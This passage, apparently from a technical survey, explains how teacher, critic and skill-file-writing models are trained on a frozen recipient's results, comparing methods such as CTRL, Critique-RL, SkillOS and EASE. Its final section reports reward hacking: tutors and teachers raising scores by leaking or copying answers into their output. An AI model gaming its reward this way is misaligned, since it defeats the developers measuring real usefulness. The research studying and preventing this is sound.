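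This reward takes a lot of computation because each one requires training a student. It also arrives only at the end of that training, so it gives little indication of which of the teacher's choices helped. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) addresses the second problem by also rewarding *learning progress*, the change in the student's performance after each step. The teacher loses one point per step until the student reaches a performance threshold, and the change in performance is added to that penalty. A step that raises the student's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.64 scores −0.96, and one that lowers it from 0.60 to 0.58 scores −1.02.

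Like the payments in Hanson's market scoring rule, the progress terms add up to the student's final performance minus its starting performance. A teacher therefore gains nothing by making the student worse and then better again. Lewandowski and colleagues cite a result that adding a term of this form does not change the best teaching policy.

### A teacher that knows the solution

Developers often train a small model on worked solutions written by a larger one, a method called *distillation*. They usually train the larger model by rewarding correct answers. This teaches it to solve problems, which is a different skill from explaining them. The reward also gives no useful signal on problems that the model never solves.

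Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, avoid both difficulties. Their teacher, developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI, receives both the question and the solution and only has to write an explanation that connects them. To compute the reward, they give a frozen student the question, the teacher's explanation in place of the student's own reasoning, and then the known solution. The student assigns a probability to each token without generating any text, and the reward combines two measures of these probabilities.

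The first measures how well the explanation prepares the student for the solution:

r_solution = average of log p(solution token) + α × minimum of log p(solution token)

This is close to the probability-based score for explanations, without the subtraction of the student's unaided score, which cancels out within a group.

The second measures how surprising the student would find the explanation itself. At each token of the explanation, Cetin and colleagues compare the teacher's probabilities for the next token with the student's. The teacher has seen the solution, whereas the student has seen only the question and the explanation so far. They measure the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart:

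D = Σ over possible tokens w of p_teacher(w) × log [p_teacher(w) / p_student(w)]

r_gap = average of D + α × maximum of D

The full reward is

reward = r_solution − λ × r_gap

with λ = 3 and α = 0.01.

Suppose the answer is 7 and the teacher's explanation begins by trying x = 7. Having seen the solution, the teacher gives the token "7" a probability of 0.9, but the student gives it 0.1. If there is only one alternative token, the divergence is 1.76. If the explanation first narrows down the possible values, so that the student gives "7" a probability of 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04. The second term therefore penalises steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer. This matters because the final student will have to produce its reasoning from the question alone.

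### What each part of the reward prevents

Cetin and colleagues trained another teacher without the divergence term. It learned to repeat the solution inside the explanation, which earned high rewards because the student could then predict the solution very easily. But students trained on these explanations averaged only 34.1% on three tests of mathematics and science, compared with 39.2% for the same model before training and 49.5% for students of the full teacher.

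The minimum and maximum keep the effect of a single bad token from being diluted in a long text. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and the student assigns a probability of 0.001 to the token that gives the answer and 1 to each of the others. The average log-probability is −0.069. If the solution had 400 tokens, the average would be only −0.017, although the student would be no more likely to produce the answer. The minimum is −6.9 in both cases, so with a weight of 0.01 it contributes −0.069 regardless of length.

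The maximum does the same for the explanation. If one step has a divergence of 2 and the other 99 tokens have 0.01 each, the average is 0.030. Adding 100 easy tokens lowers the average to 0.020 without making the hard step clearer. The maximum stays at 2, and the teacher can reduce it only by making that step easier to follow. A teacher trained without the minimum and maximum wrote explanations almost twice as long as those in the comparison data, with many repeated steps. Its students averaged 47.4%, so this part of the reward matters much less than the divergence term.

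### Does the reward predict what students learn?

During training, the frozen student reads each explanation. New students are then trained on the finished explanations. A high reward is useful only if explanations that help a model that reads them also help a model trained on them.

Cetin and colleagues tested this before the teacher's reinforcement learning began. They had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem and ranked each set by reward. They made one dataset from all the top-ranked explanations, another from all the second-ranked ones, and so on, then trained a separate student on each of the 16 datasets. The correlation between a dataset's rank and its student's performance was just over 0.89.

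This is good evidence that the reward can sort large sets of explanations. It is weaker evidence about single explanations, because random errors largely cancel when averaged over the thousands of problems in each dataset. The test also used explanations from a teacher that had not yet trained on the reward. Once a teacher has learned to maximise the reward, it might score highly without giving good explanations, as happened when there was no divergence term.

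Writing 16 explanations and keeping the top-ranked one gave students an estimated improvement of 6.7 points, about 90% of what they gained from the best rival dataset. The teacher's explanations after reinforcement learning gave 10.3 points, so sorting alone provided about two-thirds of the final benefit.

### Results against larger teachers

The teacher had 7 billion parameters and trained on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. The main comparison dataset, from the company Bespoke Labs, contains worked solutions to the same problems. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, wrote the solutions, and another model tidied them up. The table gives students' average percentage scores on AIME 2024 and MATH 500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

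| Student | Training examples | Before training | After R1's solutions | After the 7B teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32B | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The 7B teacher's explanations did better in all four comparisons, including those with students more than four times its size. The advantage was largest with 1,000 examples, where the strongest rival for the 32B student was s1, a dataset built from a Gemini model's worked solutions. The student trained on s1 averaged 66.4%, or 69.8% with an added technique for controlling how long it reasons.

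With 17,000 examples, the leads are small enough to be due to chance. Each student attempted each problem once, and AIME has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the three-test average by 1.1 points. One extra AIME problem accounts for that much of the 32B student's 1.8-point lead. On a separate coding test, the 7B student scored 34.6% with the new explanations and 36.1% with R1's solutions.

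The small teacher also benefited from the large one's output. Before reinforcement learning, it trained briefly on examples from the Bespoke dataset to learn the format, and the frozen student used to compute its rewards had trained on that dataset too. For the 32B students, Cetin and colleagues generated up to 16 explanations per problem to avoid ones that were too long. The results show that a 7B teacher can match or beat tidied-up solutions from a far larger model, but they don't show that it could have done so without any of that model's output.

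A comparison between two 7B teachers is more informative about the reward. One was trained in the usual way, by solving problems for a correctness reward, and the other by explaining known solutions. Cetin and colleagues trained a 7B student on each teacher's output, then gave both students the same further reinforcement learning. The first teacher's student averaged 38.6%, or 43.9% when GPT-4.1-mini had tidied the teacher's output, while the second teacher's student averaged 50.5% without tidying. The teachers also had different inputs and starting points, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

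The approach requires a known solution for every problem, but the teacher can explain kinds of problems it never trained on. When given number puzzles and their solutions, it wrote explanations that taught students to solve new puzzles better than direct reinforcement learning on the puzzles did.

### Training critics

A critic comments on another model's answer, and the recipient then revises the answer. The quality of the revision can serve as the critic's reward.

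Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a 770-million-parameter critic to help GPT-3, which was more than 200 times larger and stayed frozen. The critic's reward was the similarity between GPT-3's revised answer and a reference answer. One task was to sort words alphabetically, with a reward of 1 for a perfect list and a deduction for each word out of place. The test had about 1,000 lists.

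| Comment on GPT-3's answer | Lists sorted correctly after revision |
|---|---|
| None (the original answers) | 63.7% |
| From a critic that had only imitated example critiques | 38.9% |
| From the same critic after reinforcement learning | 66.1% |
| Always "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| The correct critique | 75.9% |

The example critiques described artificial mistakes that differed from GPT-3's own, so the critic that imitated them did a great deal of harm. Rewarding the revised answers fixed this. The trained critic improved on the original answers by 2.4 points, but it beat a fixed request to improve the answer by only 0.2 points, or about two lists. Its advantage over the fixed request was clearer on summarisation, where it had a word-overlap score of 52.6, compared with 50.9 for the fixed request and 55.8 for critiques written by people.

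*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic with a method called CTRL. The critic comments on a program without seeing its test results, and a frozen generator then rewrites the program. The critic earns 1 if the new version passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic and the generator both started as the same 32B coding model. The critic first learned to imitate critiques that a model had written with access to test results, then trained with GRPO in groups of eight critiques.

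An earlier attempt used PPO, which, unlike GRPO, trains a second network to predict the reward. That network's predictions were unstable, probably because a critique's value depends on the whole text and is hard to assign to its parts.

The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. Each figure is a percentage of all the problems.

| Critic | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs spoiled | Pass rate after one revision |
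|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
| The original model | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After imitation | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |

Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 3.4 points over imitation. About 2.2 points came from breaking fewer correct programs and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. GPT-4o's critiques led to slightly more repairs but also broke more correct programs. Although the critic had trained on single revisions, five rounds of critique and revision raised the pass rate further, to 16.24%.

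The critic also helped a stronger recipient that it had never trained with. GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision and 25.5% after five. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, its pass rate rose from 32.3% to 33.4% with the trained critic's comments, but to 35.4% with comments from the untrained version. So the transfer depends on the tasks as well as the recipient.

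### Why correction success can leave a critic poor at judging

A critic must decide whether an answer is right and, if it is wrong, suggest improvements. A reward for the final answer trains the first skill only indirectly. In CTRL, the average F1 score for judging programs, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 with imitation but only to 69.1 with reinforcement learning.

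Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined this problem on mathematics questions. They first rewarded a critic for each correct final answer. The critic became too conservative and tended to leave wrong answers alone. They then tried a reward of 1 when a wrong answer was corrected and 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This critic was too aggressive, prompting more corrections but not reliably stopping the recipient from changing right answers to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

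A simple example suggests why. Suppose that an answer has probability p of being right, given everything the critic has read. If the critic approves it, the recipient keeps it. If the critic objects, the recipient fixes a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoils a right one 50% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, the expected rewards are:

- approve: p
- object: 0.5p + 0.3(1 − p)

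Approving has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 0.375, so the critic should approve some answers that are probably wrong. With the second reward, approving earns 0.2p and objecting earns 0.1p + 0.3(1 − p). Objecting has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.75, so the critic should object to some answers that are probably right. An accurate judge would switch from objecting to approving at p = 0.5. The best switching point under either reward depends on how the recipient responds to criticism.

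Xi and colleagues also tried subtracting the original answer's score from the reward, but the resulting critic was just as conservative. This is unsurprising, since all critiques of the same answer share that score.

Their solution is to train in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever the recipient does next. In the second, the reward is

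1 if the revised answer is correct + 0.2 if the verdict is correct

with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The table shows results on the MATH benchmark with 7B models as critic and recipient.

| Critic | Correct answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewarded for correction, using CTRL's method | 53.9% | 71.4% |
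| Two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Rewarding correction improved the verdicts by only 4 points over imitation, while the two-stage method improved them by almost 18. The revised answers also improved, but by less. On AQuA, another mathematics test, the two-stage critic's verdicts were 6.4 points more accurate than those of the critic rewarded for correction, but the revised answers were only 0.8 points better. Xi and colleagues report the best result from each training run, so the figures for their method may be somewhat high.

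Tests with a smaller 3B critic suggest that the order of the stages matters less than rewarding verdicts at all. With the full method, 82.8% of the critic's verdicts on MATH were correct. Skipping the first stage but still rewarding verdicts in the second lowered this to 79.7%. Keeping the first stage but removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second lowered it to 77.7%. The scores after revision were 48.6%, 47.6% and 47.3%, in the same order.

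### Choosing a reward

Five methods train on how well a student or recipient performs after each artefact or set of choices. They differ mainly in what they measure and how much work each reward takes.

| Method | Artefact | What the reward measures | Work needed for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Teach | Choice of examples | How soon the student reaches a target accuracy | Training a student |
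| Sakana AI's teacher | Explanation | Probability of the solution, minus the divergence penalty | Reading a known text |
| RL4F | Critique | Similarity of the revision to a reference | Writing one revision |
| CTRL | Critique | Whether the revised program passes its tests | Writing one revision and running the tests |
| Critique-RL | Critique | Whether the verdict and the revision are correct | Checking the verdict and, in the second stage, writing one revision |

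A reward based on probability can distinguish between artefacts even when the recipient would fail with all of them. If an explanation raises the solution's probability from 0.001 to 0.004, the solution's log-probability rises by 1.39, but a pass-or-fail reward would almost always be zero with or without the explanation.

Task success, on the other hand, accepts any correct answer, however the recipient words it, and works with models that return only text. But a single attempt is a noisy measure. Suppose one critique gives the recipient a 60% chance of success and another gives it 40%. With one revision each, the better critique comes out ahead 36% of the time and behind 16% of the time, and the two tie 48% of the time. The curator's reward in *SkillOS* also has to come from what a frozen recipient does with the curator's skill files.

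The reward should ideally match how the recipient will use the artefact. This is easy for critiques, because the recipient reads them both during training and afterwards. Matching the use of training data means training a student on it, which takes much more compute. Sakana AI's teacher wrote 1,024 explanations in each of 125 steps, and training a separate student on each of these 128,000 explanations would have taken far too much compute. Having a frozen student read them added little to the training time, because writing the explanations took over 90% of it.

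Reading is a stand-in for training, but the two can give different results. Hong and Roth found that quoted sentences helped a judge, but a student learned nothing from them. A developer who uses the reading-based reward can check it during the run by occasionally training a few new students on the teacher's latest explanations. If the reward keeps rising but new students do no better than earlier ones, the teacher is no longer learning to explain better.

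## Training producers to write artefacts that are used again

A critique of one program has no further use once the recipient has revised that program. A skill file or a memory should also help with tasks that the producer has never seen. Developers train a producer to write such artefacts by rewarding it for the recipient's success on other tasks.

### How the test tasks shape the writing

Suppose that a producer watches an agent work on a faulty spreadsheet and then writes a note for the next agent. The note could give the exact fix ("change cell F12 to 4,310") or a general method ("look for numbers stored as text and convert them"). The recipient's success rates might be as follows:

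| Note | On the same file | On other files with similar faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Exact fix | 90% | 30% |
| General method | 55% | 55% |

The exact fix gains 60 points on the same file and none on other files, while the general method gains 25 points on either. If a share w of the tests reuse the same file, the reward favours the exact fix when 60w is greater than 25, which means w is above about 42%.

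The choice of recipients has a similar effect. If the developer always tests notes on an agent that forgets to save its work, a reminder to save will earn a reward, even though it would waste the time of an agent that always saves. Testing on several agents should reward advice that most of them can use.

*UMEM* (2026) applies the point about tasks in its training method, which tests each candidate memory on questions similar to the one it came from, to stop the producer from storing details that solve only the original question. A direct test of this argument about incentives would train two copies of one producer, one rewarded on the same task and one on later tasks, and compare their artefacts on new tasks. The experiments below vary other parts of the training, so they support the argument only indirectly.

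### SkillOS

*SkillOS* trains a producer to maintain a store of skill files. The producer starts as Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the recipient during training is a frozen Qwen3-8B. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a group of related tasks. On ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, each group has ten tasks of one type, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere.
2. Start with an empty store, and have the recipient attempt the first task.
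3. Show the producer a record of the attempt, the recipient's own verdict on whether it succeeded, and any related skill files. The producer can insert, update or delete files.
4. Retrieve up to five relevant files for the next task, have the recipient attempt it, and let the producer edit the store again. Continue to the end of the group.
5. Reward the producer with the recipient's success rate on every task after the first.
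6. Run the whole sequence eight times, each time from an empty store, and use GRPO to make the edits in the better sequences more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) had already trained an agent that builds a library of skills across tasks. *SkillOS* argues that the short task sequences in earlier work of this kind mostly reward adding files and give agents little practice in revising or deleting them.

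Mathematics problems have no ready-made task types, so Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each one with its topic, concepts, required skills, useful strategies and common pitfalls. One problem could follow another only if they shared a concept and a skill without being near-duplicates. The later problem also had to involve something new and be at least as difficult as the earlier one. Without such rules, a producer could earn rewards by copying the previous solution, or get no useful signal because the tasks had nothing in common.

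### The three extra terms

The full reward is

success on later tasks + 1.0 × valid operations + 0.1 × judge's rating + 0.05 × brevity

- **Valid operations** is the share of the producer's edits that run without error. It discourages malformed commands and attempts to update files that don't exist.
- **The judge's rating** comes from Qwen3-32B, which checks whether a file is general, reusable, concrete and supported by the record. It discourages vague advice, invented facts and details that matter only to one task.
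- **Brevity** is one minus the length of the store divided by the length of the text that the producer read. It discourages pasting the whole record into the store.

With nine later tasks, one more success adds 0.11 to the reward. Raising the judge's rating from 0 to 1 throughout the group adds 0.10. If the producer reads 5,000 tokens at each step, keeping the store at 500 tokens instead of 4,500 adds 0.04, about a third as much as one more success.

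Removing the judge's rating lowered the recipient's success rate on ALFWorld from 61.2% to 58.6%, and removing the brevity term lowered it to 60.0%. Using random task sequences instead of related groups lowered it the most, to 57.3%. This fits the argument for testing on related tasks, but the full method's three runs had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, which is larger than any of these drops. *SkillOS* does not report a version without the term for valid operations.

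### Results on ALFWorld

The table shows success rates on 140 test tasks with three recipients.

| Producer | Qwen3-8B recipient | Qwen3-32B recipient | Gemini 2.5 Pro recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 54.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.1% | 59.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training | 50.7% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 61.2% | 68.6% | 80.2% |

With the Qwen3-8B recipient, the trained producer raised the success rate from 47.9% to 61.2%, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it only to 50.7%. The trained producer's lead over Gemini shrinks from 10.5 points with the weakest recipient to 0.9 with the strongest. *SkillOS* suggests that Gemini's files didn't suit the small model's abilities. Another possible explanation is that the trained producer had practised on ALFWorld's training tasks and Gemini hadn't. A strong recipient may also need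 less of what the producer learned there.

The training did teach more than facts about one environment. Producers trained on mathematics problems also helped recipients with household and shopping tasks.

The producer mostly inserted files early in training, then spent a growing share of its edits on updating them. The store came to include more files on general matters, such as how to check a result and what to do when a plan fails. A reward over later tasks should have this effect, but the judge also rewards generality, so either could have caused the change.

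### Why the task reward is not uplift

The task reward in *SkillOS* is a success rate, with no subtraction for what the recipient would have achieved with an empty store. As with the group of checklists in the basic training loop, comparing the eight stores on the same tasks ranks them against each other but can't show that any of them is better than no store. The evidence that a store helps comes from the separate test on ALFWorld.

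A store can lower the recipient's score. As the recipient, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 58.6% on ALFWorld with an earlier memory method called MemP and 61.2% without memory. A developer could check for this during training by adding one run with an empty store for each group, which would increase the recipient's work by about an eighth.

### Writing after the task is known

A producer that writes skill files in advance has to guess what later tasks will need. In *Just-in-Time Memory*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that writing in advance permanently loses information. Their system stores full records of attempts that it judges successful. When a new task arrives, the producer reads the task and the most relevant records, then writes a short briefing for the recipient. The system discards the briefing afterwards, and the producer's reward is the recipient's success on that task.

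With Qwen3-8B as both producer and recipient, this method reached 77.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 61.2% for *SkillOS*. The comparison is inexact because Zhou and colleagues trained their producer for 100 updates instead of 60, and they probably did not rerun the baselines, whose scores match those published in *SkillOS* to the decimal. But their method also did better without any training, at 60.5% compared with 53.1%.

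Hiding the new task from the trained producer lowered success on ALFWorld by up to 11.4 points, depending on the recipient, so much of the benefit comes from tailoring the artefact to the task. In one example, the producer wrote advice on heating for a task with a potato and advice on placement for a task with a newspaper, both from the same old record. Withholding the old records lowered success by up to 14.8 points, which suggests the producer used them and did not just work out the new task for itself.

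Rewards also take less compute, because eight briefings for one task need eight attempts by the recipient, while eight sequences of ten tasks need 80. In use, however, the producer has to read long records and write a new briefing for every task. Zhou and colleagues found that the recipient used fewer tokens than with other memory methods, but they didn't count the producer's tokens. Their approach suits an owner who can run the producer each time, but not someone who publishes a skill file for strangers and has to write it before seeing their tasks.

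### Producers trained for one recipient

Rewarding a producer for success on later tasks does not make its artefacts suit other recipients. In *EASE*, Xiong and Tan (2026) used the *SkillOS* method to train three producers, each with a different recipient, and tested each producer with every recipient. They then trained shared producers with all three recipients. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, which are lower than those in *SkillOS*, partly because they used a different set of test tasks and gave each task type equal weight.

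| Producer trained with | Qwen3-8B recipient | Qwen3-32B recipient | GPT-OSS-120B recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No producer | 39.6% | 46.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| All three, recipient not described | 47.5% | 60.2% | 64.5% |
| All three, with a model card | 49.3% | 64.8% | 68.2% |
| All three, with a behaviour profile (EASE) | 55.0% | 69.7% | 73.1% |

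On ALFWorld and two other benchmarks, mismatched producers scored 2.3 to 10.0 points lower than the matched one. Task order alone can change a score by about 3 points, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. But the matched producer scored highest of the three in all nine combinations of recipient and benchmark, which would be unlikely if matching made no difference.

On ALFWorld, even mismatched producers were better than none. On the other two benchmarks, the producer trained with GPT-OSS-120B lowered the Qwen3-8B recipient's score, from 24.9 to 22.1 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated laboratory tasks, and from 33.3 to 32.1 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

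*SkillOS* reported that its producer transfers well to other recipients. The two findings are compatible, because *SkillOS* compared the transferred producer only with no store or an untrained producer, and never trained a matched producer for the larger recipients. Zhou and colleagues did compare against a matched producer, and theirs lost only 1.4 points when they moved it from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4. Differences between recipients may matter less when a briefing is written for one specific task, or the gap may be small because both scores were already above 86%.

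### Describing the recipient to the producer

EASE gives the producer a profile of the recipient's behaviour over its last 16 tasks, including how often its actions were rejected by the environment, how quickly it recovered from errors, how many steps it took and how often it retrieved skill files. A recipient that keeps attempting impossible actions might need files that list what to check first, while one that rarely does could do better with shorter advice. The producer also sees a model card with basic facts such as the recipient's size.

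Without the recipient's model card or behaviour profile, the shared producer did worse than the matched one for every recipient. It still beat five of the six mismatched pairings on ALFWorld, so training with several recipients seems to produce a useful compromise. Adding the model card narrowed the gap. With the profile added as well, the shared producer outperformed the matched producers, so the profile helped more than the card.

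Another change in EASE complicates the comparison with the matched producers. *SkillOS* gives every edit in a sequence the same credit, even the one after the last task, which can't affect any result. Xiong and Tan train only on edits that meet two conditions:

- A later search retrieves the edited file, or would have retrieved the old version if the producer had left it alone.
- With the retrieved files, the recipient's actions differ from its usual actions without skill files by more than those usual runs differ from one another.

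The second condition detects any change in behaviour, whether or not it is an improvement. Removing both conditions lowered success by 4.8 to 6.5 points. EASE leads the matched producers on ALFWorld by only 3.4 to 5.0 points, so without the conditions it would on average have fallen behind them. A fairer test of the profile would give the matched producers the same two conditions.

Xiong and Tan also tested three recipients not used in training (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash). On ALFWorld, EASE raised their success rates by 9.0 to 10.0 points over having no store. Averaged over the three benchmarks, EASE beat the best *SkillOS* producer by 3.8, 2.7 and 2.1 points, respectively. The comparison is demanding because Xiong and Tan chose the best of three *SkillOS* producers separately for each recipient and benchmark, after seeing the scores.

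The uplift of single edits was measured by undoing one edit at a time and rerunning the recipient with both versions of the store. On ALFWorld, an edit by EASE raised success by an average of 2.67 percentage points, compared with 1.67 for an edit by the matched producers. Each method had 600 paired comparisons, so these averages amount to 16 and 10 additional successes, a difference that could easily be chance.

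### Skills from whole tasks or from subtasks

How much of a task each skill file covers also affects whether later tasks can use it. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared skills drawn from whole tasks with skills drawn from subtasks. The producers were untrained, and the study covered 11 models and 809 tasks involving phone and computer apps, office documents and data analysis. One agent completed each task and then wrote one skill. Another divided the task into subtasks and wrote a skill after each. Both could retrieve five skills at a time, either as written notes or as code.

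| Skills from | No skills | Written notes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1% | 20.9% (−1.2) | 18.0% (−4.1) |
| Subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% (+1.9) | 25.3% (+0.5) |

The two agents work differently, so each needs its own baseline. To separate the effect of the skills from that of the agents, Feng and colleagues also gave the subtask skills to the agent that worked straight through. It did better with these than with its own skills on all three benchmarks. They say this is because different tasks often share steps, such as logging in to an app, but seldom follow the same procedure from start to finish.

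The averages don't show the large differences between models. On the app tasks, notes from whole tasks raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 7.4% to 18.0% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 68.1% to 58.0%.

Feng and colleagues also propose a score that estimates a skill's usefulness without running the recipient. It uses an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that the similarity of their meanings can be calculated:

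utility = specificity × abstractness

*Specificity* is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other. *Abstractness* is the effective share of tasks to which the skill is relevant. If there are 100 tasks, a skill equally similar to all of them has an abstractness of 1, and a skill whose relevance is spread evenly over five has an abstractness of 0.05. Multiplying specificity by abstractness penalises both vague skills that match no task closely and narrow skills that match only a few.

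Success rose with the average utility score of the retrieved skills, from 14.0% to 24.5% for the agent that worked straight through and from 22.8% to 31.0% for the one that used subtasks. Feng and colleagues also split a set of skills in half by utility and reran the same tasks with each half, and the higher-scoring half led to more successes. Typical tasks being easier and also resembling more skills could explain the first result, but not the second, because both halves were tested on the same tasks. The score depends on the skill and the tasks but not on the recipient, so it can't predict the mismatches that Xiong and Tan found.

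A developer could combine these ideas by training a producer to write a skill after each subtask and rewarding it for success on later tasks. None of these experiments tests that combination.

### When other people's agents benefit

In all these experiments, one developer controls both the producer and the recipient, so the developer who funds the writing also benefits from it. If the two models have different owners, the producer's owner may have little reason to make it write for reuse. This is an argument from incentives that these studies do not test.

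Suppose that turning a rough note into a general checklist costs $20, and that the checklist saves 50 cents per repair. The producer's owner has 10 repairs to do, and other owners have 90. The checklist saves $50 in total, so it is worth writing, but the producer's owner would save only $5 and pay $20. If the other owners paid a share s of their $45 savings, writing it would be worthwhile for the producer's owner when

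5 + 45s > 20

or when s is above one-third.

The same problem affects which recipient the producer learns to write for. Training a *SkillOS* producer on ALFWorld took 16 high-end GPUs about three days, and an owner who pays for this will naturally train it with their own recipient. Other people's recipients could then do up to 10 points worse than with a matched producer, while the owner who chose the training would not be affected.

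Payments for measured benefit could change this, and market scoring rules or Shapley values could be used to divide them. The payments should depend on uplift. If a producer received a fixed amount for every success, at the rates in *SkillOS* it would be paid for 61.2 successes per 100 tasks, although the recipient would have achieved 47.9 without the artefact. But to measure uplift, the other owners must also run their agents without the artefact and report the results honestly, and those who pay according to uplift would save money by under-reporting it.

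*SkillOS* leaves open how to assign credit when a shared skill file helps one agent and harms another, and how to settle conflicts when several agents edit the same store.

Effort is a poor guide to benefit, although it would be simpler to reward. *SkillEvolBench* (2026) tested ten models with curated skill files that the agents could not revise. On average, the files lowered the success rate and added about 8 cents to the cost of each attempted task.

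## How a producer can raise the score without being useful

A producer trained on a recipient's score learns whatever raises that score. The checklist writer could include the answers to the test files or tailor its advice to one agent's habits. It could also make the agent worse at working without the checklist, or make each repair take far longer. Researchers have so far seen only some of these false gains in training.

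### Handing over the answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a mathematics tutor with a method that later work calls TutorRL. The tutor, a 7B Qwen model, discusses a problem with a frozen Llama student for up to 16 turns. The student then attempts the problem several times with the whole dialogue still in its context. The tutor's reward is the share of correct answers. The tutor can raise this reward by stating the answer in the dialogue, because the student then only has to copy it.

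To discourage this, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues subtract a penalty, λ, whenever a judge model flags the tutor for leaking the answer or teaching badly. They trained tutors with different values of λ and tested them on 500 new problems. The gains are in percentage points.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's success rate | Dialogues that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +11.3 | 29.3% |
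| λ = 0 | +36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | +30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | +25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | +24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | +29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | +21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor with no penalty had the largest gain and leaked the solution in nine out of ten dialogues. Tutors with little or no penalty often stated solutions outright or asked questions such as "2+3=?", even when prompted not to.

The right penalty depends on how much telling the student the answer raises the score. Suppose that good teaching gets the student to a 60% success rate and telling gets it to 100%. Telling then scores higher unless the penalty λ is above 0.4, or above 0.8 if the judge catches only half of the leaks. If the penalty is very large, though, the tutor can avoid it by giving hardly any help.

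Other producers have also raised their scores by giving away the answer. In *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a tutor for groups of medical students learned to reveal the diagnosis early when its reward emphasised whether the group reached it. Sakana AI's teacher model repeated the solution inside its explanations when its reward had no divergence penalty. This can also happen without training, so SkillsBench screens its skill files for copied answers.

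A producer that tells the recipient the answer has failed only if the owner wants the recipient to be able to solve other problems afterwards, and the reward doesn't measure that.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that telling would no longer raise the score. Their method, EDUARDO, also trains a tutor against a frozen Llama student, but it differs from TutorRL in four ways:

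- **A variant problem.** The student's final test is a new problem with the same solution method but different numbers or a different story. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants, and Macina and colleagues kept one only if the model reached the stated answer again without seeing it.
- **Masking.** During the test, the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor said. The student sees only its own side of the dialogue.
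- **A prior.** The student attempts the variant 16 times before any dialogue takes place. Its success rate in these attempts is the baseline, so nothing the tutor says can lower it.
- **Two gates.** A judge model decides whether everything the tutor said was correct and whether the tutor avoided handing over the solution. Failing either gate replaces the reward with a fixed penalty.

In one problem, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. The trick is to notice that m² − 2m equals 7, so the answer is 8. In the variant, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student must find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. Having copied "8" doesn't help the student on the variant. The mask removes the trick if only the tutor stated it, but if the student wrote it down in its own turn, the student can read it during the test and use it again.

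Write p₀ for the student's success rate on the variant before the dialogue and p₁ for its success rate afterwards. The learning gain, Δ, is

Δ = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) if p₁ is above p₀

Δ = p₁ − p₀ otherwise

The first line is the normalised gain, and the reward is

- Δ × γ if the dialogue passes both gates and Δ is positive
- Δ if it passes both gates and Δ is zero or negative
- −0.2 if it fails either gate

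The factor γ is 1 if every tutor turn stays within 150 visible tokens and 512 tokens of private reasoning, and it shrinks towards 0 as turns exceed these limits.

Suppose the student solves the variant 40% of the time before the dialogue and 58% afterwards. The normalised gain is (0.58 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.18/0.60, or 0.30. The reward depends on how the tutor achieved it:

| Dialogue | Δ | Reward |
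|---|---|---|
| Passes both gates, within the token limits | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Passes both gates, but every turn has 300 visible tokens | 0.30 | 0.15 |
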